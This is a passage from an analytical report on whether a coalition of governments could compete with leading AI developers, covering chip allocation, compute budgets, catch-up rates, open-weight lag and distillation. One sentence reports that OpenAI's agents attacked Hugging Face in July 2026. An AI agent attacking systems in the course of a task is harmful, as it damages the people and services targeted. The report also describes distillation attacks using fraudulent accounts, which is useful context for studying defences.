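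Phillips-Robins and colleagues mostly explain which countries get data centres, while Chiam and colleagues explain how many chips there are to put in them, so they disagree less than they seem to. In 2026, chips probably limited the world's total computing capacity, while power and permits determined who could use them. A coalition would face both limits, and power and permits would be a bigger obstacle for it than for a company building in Texas. Power could also become the main limit again. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

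### How scarce chips are allocated

Buyers have already reserved much of the supply for the next two years. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. About $203 billion of the total is for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia also reserved packaging capacity for 800,000 to 850,000 wafers in 2026, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That is about as many as TSMC's lines could package in a year at their end-of-2025 rate.

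Nvidia also helps suppliers pay for new capacity and then uses it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports a deal worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and billions more for another packaging firm, SPIL. Kinsus, which makes the small boards that chips sit on (substrates), plans to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Nvidia has said it may also prepay suppliers.

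Large customers make similar reservations with Nvidia. In August 2026 Amazon's cloud division committed to another 2 million GPUs by the middle of 2028. Nvidia expects about 1.5 million GPUs to fill a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio. At that ratio, Amazon's order would fill more than 5 gigawatts of data centres, over twice the expected capacity of all Europe's AI data centres at the end of 2026. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts.

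OpenAI can't borrow on that scale alone. Nvidia says the leading developers are growing faster than their credit allows, so it is helping to finance them. It has invested nearly $50 billion in them and is working with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion more from outside investors. It is also providing $105 billion of credit support for the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. This financing goes to the companies that a coalition would be trying to rival. Nvidia expects developers with this kind of backing to provide about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Some critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia is funding its own customers. Nvidia replies that it could move the chips to someone else if a customer failed.

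A new buyer would probably also pay more. Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honour the prices in existing orders. It plans to raise prices for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 but hasn't said by how much.

A coalition that is slow to build could also wait longer for chips. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged giving chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest. Ten governments that had not yet agreed where to put a cluster would not be a high priority. SiliconANGLE advises corporate buyers to sign multi-year contracts for named quantities, with older chips or another region as a fallback. Governments that budget one year at a time may find multi-year contracts difficult.

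Nvidia has good reasons to sell to a coalition. States and smaller cloud companies, unlike Google and Amazon, usually don't design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Its "sovereign AI" sales, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. Nvidia also guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income so that banks will lend to them, and it has $32 billion of such agreements.

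The chips for one cluster would also be a small order for Nvidia. Huang put the cost of a new one-gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $40 billion. The total is well above the typical $38 billion per gigawatt because the newest systems fit more computing into each watt. At the same share, Nvidia would receive about $40 billion for the nearly $60 billion cluster in the Grok 4 example. That is about five weeks of its data-centre sales, which were $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. A coalition that had a site and ordered a year or two ahead could plausibly get that many chips. To keep pace with a leading developer, it would have to place a much larger order every year, competing with buyers who have already reserved most of the capacity that TSMC and the memory makers can add.

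A slowdown among the leading developers would change this. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) mentions growing calls for American developers to slow down deliberately, and quotes market analyst Zavier Wong, who thinks chipmakers would quickly feel any cut in spending by the biggest buyers. Nvidia would then be holding hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments and would be eager to sell to a coalition with money.

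### What weakens and what protects Nvidia

The main threat to Nvidia is large customers with their own chips, above all Google and Amazon. Google's demand for HBM is growing faster than anyone else's, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips. AMD sells chips to anyone and has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI developers.

So far this competition has had little visible effect on Nvidia's sales. Its revenue from hyperscalers grew 71 per cent in the year to October 2026, about as fast as their total investment had been growing, so their own chips don't seem to have reduced Nvidia's share of their budgets yet. Sales to other customers nearly tripled. When an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, avoided a direct answer.

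Nvidia is partly protected from competitors by CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its chips. Huang also argued that most companies lack the skills to combine chips, switches and software from several suppliers, so they prefer to buy a complete system. Nvidia's chips can also run almost every kind of model, which makes them easier to rent out and therefore easier to borrow against. Huang has a commercial interest in making these arguments, but the growth in Nvidia's sales outside the hyperscalers supports them. Nvidia also has ties to many of its customers through its shares in other companies, which were worth $109.7 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026).

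CUDA would matter less to a joint developer than to most buyers. Anthropic does much of its work on Amazon's and Google's chips, so a company with good enough engineers can manage without CUDA. The reserved supply would be a bigger obstacle. AMD, Google and Amazon need the same TSMC wafers and memory as Nvidia, so a coalition that ordered from AMD instead would still depend on how much of both AMD had reserved. It would gain some bargaining power over price, but probably not many more chips.

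### Investigations of Nvidia

Under President Biden, the US Justice Department began examining Nvidia's conduct, and it was still doing so in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have looked into whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, which use technology Nvidia licensed from a start-up in 2025. They have also asked how Nvidia might harm its rivals by using Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models that it is buying for $12.93 billion. The department hasn't sued, and such investigations often take years.

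The question about allocation matters most for a coalition. If small buyers must buy Nvidia's switches to get enough of its chips, they can't save money by buying cheaper switches elsewhere. Banning that requirement would help them, but it wouldn't increase the supply of wafers or memory.

Authorities in the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, South Korea and China have also opened inquiries. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in a market study the next year they raised concerns about price fixing, restricted production and unfair contracts. The British authority hadn't taken formal action by December 2025, when Kirkwood judged that the scrutiny of Nvidia had largely stalled. Windows Central's *NVIDIA violated the anti-monopoly law* (2025) reports that in September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust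 law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli chip design company, and said it would continue investigating.

Kirkwood thinks that governments' ambitions to build AI infrastructure with Nvidia could undermine antitrust efforts against the company. France, for example, has investigated Nvidia and is also one of its main sovereign AI markets. Coalition members would be in the same position and might hesitate to bring a case against a supplier that decides how soon they get their chips.

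## How much compute does a competitor need?

A coalition that ordered a year or two ahead could plausibly get the chips for one large cluster. With about 100,000 H100s, it could train a model as large as those leading developers released in 2025. It would have needed about nine times that much compute to match OpenAI's research compute at the end of that year.

### One large training run

A training run takes as many seconds as its total number of operations divided by the number the cluster completes each second. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. This is half the 8-bit figure behind the H100e unit, because developers have mostly trained models with more precise 16-bit numbers. Suppose the cluster reaches 40 per cent of that peak:

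100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that speed, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

OpenAI seems to have done something similar in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

The result depends heavily on the 40 per cent figure. With the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume, the run would take 165 to 386 days, though their range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. They assume only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. Chips work less efficiently in this phase because the model spends much of it writing answers. If half of the operations were reinforcement learning at 10 per cent of peak, the whole run would take about a year.

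A year is probably too long for a training run. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that waited could start with better chips and methods and still finish sooner. So the coalition would want more than 100,000 chips if its run included that much reinforcement learning.

Even so, one run is affordable. With chips running at 40 per cent of peak performance, it would use about 350 million chip-hours. Renting them at $2 an hour, a typical price in 2024, would cost about $700 million, and Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $3 gives roughly $500 million to $1 billion. Many governments could pay that alone if they found a cloud company with enough spare chips. Runs of this size are also becoming more common. Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the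 start of 2030. That threshold is a fifth of Grok 4's total, but no model in Epoch AI's data exceeded it until early 2025.

### The research behind the run

The coalition would still have to know what to train. Leading developers learn this mostly through experiments, which is why only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

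The $5 billion is partly an estimate. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, which it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes the period was two years and therefore counts $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Even if all of the $500 million came out of the training budget, five-sixths of that budget went to something else.

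The press reports rely on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research. But the final training runs are such a small part of the total that fairly large errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

The next table gives compute budgets for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's research compute includes the company's own use of Claude, because Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) doesn't separate the two.

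| Developer and period | All compute | Research compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | not disclosed |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least $1.2 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.0 billion | at least $5.9 billion |

With its $8 billion for 2025, OpenAI could have rented enough chips for about eleven runs the size of Grok 4. If it again spends half of its budget on research in 2026, it could afford about 36 such runs. OpenAI's computing costs were about $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), so the 2026 total implies average growth of about 2.3-fold a year over nine years.

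OpenAI isn't unusual in this. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind had on the order of a million H100e for research at the end of 2025, though it bases this on a vague line in Alphabet's accounts. Matching either developer's research compute would have taken roughly a gigawatt of data centres, which costs nearly ten times as much as the $4 billion cluster for one run.

A coalition with only that cluster would also have to stop experimenting for five months while it trained its model. If the run went badly, the coalition would have little compute left for another attempt. A developer with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time, according to Epoch AI. It can try many approaches and use the best of them for its largest run. So one successful run would show that a coalition can train a large model, but it would be little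 evidence that the coalition could find the next improvement by itself.

### How much a project without customers saves

A joint developer with few users could do without most of the compute used to serve customers. For OpenAI, that would have been about half of its compute in 2025, up from about a quarter in 2024, because its spending on inference grew much faster than its spending on research.

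Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Free use of Claude took at most another 7 per cent. A project that served no users but did everything else Anthropic did would therefore still need at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute.

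Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. It could presumably have sold more by moving chips away from research, but it still used most of its chips for training, research and internal work. This is fairly good evidence that a leading developer considers research compute very valuable, although Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

Research also requires inference, because developers run existing models to generate training data and, increasingly, to write code and carry out experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was roughly doubling every month. Such growth can't last long, but if agents end up doing much of the research, a project without customers will save a smaller share of compute than OpenAI's 2025 figures suggest.

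The saving is also small compared with the leaders' growth. A company that quadruples its compute every year doubles it every six months, so halving the target gains the coalition six months. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the gain is about nine months. At Anthropic's split, where the saving is at most a third, the coalition gains less than four months on a leader whose compute quadruples every year.

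A coalition without customers would also need taxpayers or investors to pay for its research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it had about two-thirds of its revenue left, or nearly $11 billion, almost twice the $5.9 billion that went to training, research and internal use. A coalition that copied Anthropic's research without its customers would save about $3 billion of compute in six months but give up $16.3 billion in sales.

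### A moving target

Suppose a group of governments had agreed at the end of 2025 to buy as much compute as OpenAI then used, about 1.74 million H100e, and received it two years later, a typical wait for a new American data centre. By then, the coalition would have one sixteenth as much compute as OpenAI if OpenAI's fleet kept quadrupling every year, or about one sixth as much if the fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with worldwide chip sales.

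OpenAI's plan falls between these cases. It expects its power capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean 2.5-fold growth a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, which made OpenAI's compute grow about a third faster each year than its power capacity from 2023 to 2025. If that continues, its fleet will grow about 3.4-fold a year, and the coalition's pool will be about one eleventh the size of OpenAI's fleet when it arrives.

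The coalition could keep buying chips after that. Let L be the leader's compute and C the coalition's at the start, and let g and h be the factors by which they grow each year. After t years the leader has L × gᵗ and the coalition has C × hᵗ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the time the coalition needs to catch up, where ln is the natural logarithm:

t = ln(L/C) / ln(h/g)

A smaller coalition catches up only if its compute grows by a larger factor each year (h) than the leader's (g). If both grow equally fast, the coalition stays ln(L/C) / ln(g) years behind, where L is the leader's compute and C is the coalition's. For example, a coalition with a sixteenth of the leader's compute stays two years behind if both quadruple their compute every year.

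To close that gap, the coalition's compute has to grow much faster than the leader's. If it grew eightfold a year while the leader's quadrupled, catching up would take ln(16) / ln(2) = 4 years. By then, the coalition's compute would have grown more than 4,000-fold to about 7 billion H100e, over 350 times everything chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The leader would have to reach the same total, so such a race is very unlikely.

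The formula assumes that growth rates stay constant and that both sides use their compute equally well, though better methods could make up for some missing chips. L and C should measure the same kind of compute, so a coalition that only wants to match the leader's research should compare its research compute with the leader's, and g may then be different. OpenAI's total compute spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while its research compute spending rose about 1.6-fold. At Anthropic, spending on training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, faster than total compute spending.

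### What could slow the leaders

OpenAI's longer-term plans suggest that its growth will slow. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes a memo in which OpenAI told investors to expect roughly 30 gigawatts by 2030. If its power capacity rises from 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to 30 at the end of 2030, that is growth of only 36 per cent a year. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, OpenAI's compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

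A separate spending target gives a similar result. OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a source cited in The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says* (2026). If that total includes the $50 billion for 2026, spending would have to grow by about 45 per cent a year to reach it. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so OpenAI would be buying roughly 1.9 times as much compute each year as the year before. Both plans date from the first months of 2026, and OpenAI may well raise them if its sales keep growing.

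The companies that build data centres for the leading developers could also run short of money. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70 per cent a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, grew about 23 per cent. On those trends, the five together would be spending more than they brought in by around the third quarter of 2026. After that they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their investment.

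By November 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were all spending more than their operations brought in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The five hyperscalers had invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's trends had implied that spending would overtake operating income later, in early 2027 for Google's parent company and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta.

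Running out of spare cash hasn't yet stopped these companies from investing, because they have sold shares and borrowed. Analysts expect them to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027. That would probably mean slower growth than in 2026, but analysts' recent forecasts have been too low. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

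The leading developers have their own financing risks. OpenAI raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it hoped for in its latest funding round. Anthropic is in a stronger position, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it has signed contracts for about $800 billion of compute, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October. If revenue stops growing, Anthropic will struggle to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

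Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning the compute and using it. On that estimate, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of around 2030. This helps a coalition that is behind, because its smaller projects have shorter lead times, but the advantage shrinks as it approaches the leader's size.

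Compute per training run may also grow more slowly because runs cannot keep getting longer. They have been getting about 1.4 times longer every year, which has contributed about a third of their growth in compute. On that trend they will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, and developers would then need more chips to keep the same pace. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can feasibly continue to 2030. Construction shows little sign of slowing so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year.

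The next table applies the catch-up formula to a coalition that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, slightly more than the one eleventh in the example based on OpenAI's plan.

| Leader's growth per year | Coalition grows 2.5-fold | Coalition grows 4-fold | Coalition grows 8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | never | never | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | never | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.8-fold | 7.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |

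The bottom row is close to OpenAI's plans for the years after 2027. A coalition that quadrupled its compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would then catch up in about three years.

Whether the coalition could grow that fast depends on why the leader slowed down. If TSMC and the memory makers couldn't produce enough chips, the coalition would face the same shortage, with less production capacity reserved and less experience. If investors lost confidence, chips would become easier to get, and governments could keep buying when private companies couldn't. For example, Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either company can cancel it on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. If Anthropic could no longer afford it, SpaceXAI would need a new customer for a very large number of working chips.

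## Can better methods or copying make up for less compute?

The catch-up formula assumes that a coalition and a leading developer get equally good models from the same compute. Supporters of a smaller pool can point to cases where this was badly wrong. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total. The 100,000-chip cluster that needs 145 days for Grok 4 could do that much computation in less than two days.

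### How quickly the compute for a given ability falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. Estimates of the yearly improvement range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, calculates a threefold gain from the falling price of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It uses only open models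 so that changes in profit margins don't distort the result. The close agreement may be partly luck, since Amodei's figure is a guess and the Gundlach estimate is based on the cost of running models.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate, 1.6-fold. It holds training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out any gains from improving either.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach that level and measures how fast that minimum falls. This counts every way of catching up, including better data and copying, but it also depends heavily on how wasteful the first model to reach a level was. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out in the same month as Grok 4 and scored 146 with about a hundredth of the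 compute, so most of Kimi K2.5's apparent progress over Grok 4 had already been made the month Grok 4 came out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the author notes that levels without such a wasteful first model still show progress of 16-fold to 26-fold a year. Many closed models are missing because their training compute isn't public, and the author expects that this makes the estimate too low.

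The table shows how long a coalition with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to wait to match an existing model.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed halves every | A tenth of the compute is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

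A follower can see what has already worked, so the higher rates may fit it better. But part of the difference between threefold and 16-fold probably comes from copying, which a coalition can't do unless others let it see their models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide a check on these estimates because most of their developers have far less compute than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind.

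The actual lag is much shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a later estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which advocates open models, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

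The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture, about the same as in Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, down from six to ten. But its joint test of Kimi K3 with an American government institute showed a large gap on the hardest tasks. The institutes gave models 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's engine to exploit. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

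Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are, since developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. However, the people running private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

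All these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also estimates how long the follower would need to match the leader's current best model. By the first method, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026. By the second, Moonshot would need almost nine months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The two estimates differ because Mythos Preview was a large jump, and a follower that was four months behind the old frontier can be much further behind the new one.

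Even so, by most of these measures, developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed within about half a year of them. These developers meet the standard of staying within a fixed lag, but no coalition of governments has done so.

### What DeepSeek's costs left out

The best-known example of catching up with less compute is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1, and by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is 4 × 10²⁵.

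At the chip speed and rental price used for Grok 4, R1's training would cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek published almost exactly that figure for V3, the model it turned into R1. It multiplied the chip-hours in V3's final training by $2, so the figure leaves out salaries. DeepSeek noted that it also excludes earlier research and experiments.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what a frontier project by middle powers would require, calls such figures wildly misleading. A new project would also have to pay for experiments and for running its own coding agents, and the training that follows the main phase has become much more expensive since 2025. But correcting for this doesn't remove DeepSeek's advantage. If final training made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, its research compute would have cost $25 million to $46 million in total, about a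 hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

DeepSeek could spend so little partly because it developed efficient methods and partly because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Knowing that something is possible helps developers avoid many failed experiments, but rarely all of them. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI mentions hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. With few published details to go on, an academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 per cent on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

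### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is a more direct form of copying. A developer gives a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In the original method, the weaker model also learns the probability the stronger one assigned to every possible next word. Outsiders rarely get that information and usually have to train on the finished text alone. Both methods require access to the stronger model.

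Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI roughly calculates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens.

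It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI guesses that a follower can get close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, and can match a narrow skill with much less than that. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its training, so it reduced the compute needed by at most a factor of six in that case.

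The results of distilling R1 show why narrow skills take less compute to copy. A distilled model with 1.5 billion active parameters, against R1's 37 billion, scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97, but only 34 per cent on difficult science questions where R1 scored 72. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents and likewise found that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities. A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes compute and a large collection of practice tasks.

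Leading developers are also making copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's models, but nobody has published technical evidence, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

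A coalition of governments could hardly use fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI generally prohibits customers from training competing models on its outputs. The coalition could ask a leading developer for permission or distil open-weight models whose licences allow it. Distilling open-weight models is realistic, but they are already months behind the leading models.

### Why the leader keeps its advantage

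Better methods help a coalition catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. If both become four times as efficient, a leader with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Some methods help the larger developer more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's measured efficiency gain to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Leaders can also read what followers publish and pay more for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

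Distillation is the main exception, since it transfers ability from the stronger model to the weaker one. Epoch AI concludes that it probably narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, which fits the observed lag fairly well. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold saving would reduce a tenfold shortage to 2.5-fold and put a follower about seven months behind. A sixfold saving would put it about four months behind, as long as its own compute grew as fast as the leader's.

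A leader could take away most of this saving by keeping its best models to itself, because followers couldn't collect those models' answers or even learn what the models can do. The published lags already exclude unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview at least six weeks before its launch.

The leader may gain a further advantage by using AI to do AI research, since better models and more chips could help it develop even better models faster. If this doubled the leader's pace and left the follower's unchanged, the follower would fall behind by another year's worth of progress every year. Leicht thinks a permanent follower would never have good enough coding agents to keep up, and notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

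So far the effect of automated research seems modest. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, though it expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in pace. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the frontier was rising by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, but that is an average since the first reasoning models and could hide a recent acceleration. There is some evidence of an acceleration at Anthropic. scaling01 calculated that its models were improving by 18 points a year without Mythos Preview and 25 with it, compared with about 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. However, one unusually good model can change such a trend a lot, and Mythos Preview's performance may be due more to its size than to automated research.

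Followers don't seem to be falling behind yet either. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Followers can also use open-weight models in their own research. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was about as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Automation would give the leader a much larger advantage if it kept its best research systems private and they were far better than anything a coalition could download or rent.

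### Is a fast follower worth having?

Leicht argues that middle powers shouldn't build a fast follower as a response to dependence on the United States, even if they can. If the American government restricts access to the best models, and those models determine which countries lead economically and militarily, then a model that is months behind is no substitute. The follower would also have trouble learning from models it can't access. If everyone can buy the best models, importing them is better and cheaper than building a follower.

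The argument is convincing for those two extremes, but access can also be delayed, partial or unreliable.

The evidence on delayed access supports Leicht. A domestic follower improves on imports only if its lag behind the leader's private models is shorter than the delay before foreigners can buy them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about equally capable, went on sale in June, so outsiders waited about three and a half months. By Raschka's measure, no open-weight model reached Fable 5's level until Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A follower would have delivered a similar model five months after customers could buy Fable 5. The delay would have to be closer to a year for the follower to deliver first, but a follower that relies on distillation can't start copying a model until the delay is over.

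Leicht's argument is weaker if access is only partial. A country might be able to buy a leading model for office work but not for defence or cybersecurity, or might be unwilling to send secret data to an American company. For those uses, the alternative to its own model would be no model at all, so even one six months behind could be very useful. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Leicht accepts that follower models offer secure access and can be trained further on private data. He supports encouraging them through ordinary economic policy, but not as the aim of a large joint project.

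A follower could also insure a country against losing access to the leader's models. When the American government shut down Fable 5 for a time in 2026, a country with its own model would have lost several months of progress instead of losing AI altogether. The value of this protection depends on how likely a shutdown is and how long it lasts.

A coalition can already download an open-weight model for free, but it needs suitable machines to run the model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more AI chips for serving it, according to Tom's Hardware. Pooled compute would therefore be useful as a reserve for running existing models, at a tiny fraction of the cost of developing new ones.

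That reserve would become outdated if developers stopped releasing open models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta has moved away from open releases. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* predicts that security agencies will press for restrictions as open models become more dangerous. It also warns that a country using second-best models would be less efficient across its whole economy, while the leaders would earn the money to fund their next round of development. So a small follower project makes sense mainly for maintaining skills and keeping a fallback up to date, and a coalition would have to weigh its cost against those limited benefits.

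### Betting on a new method

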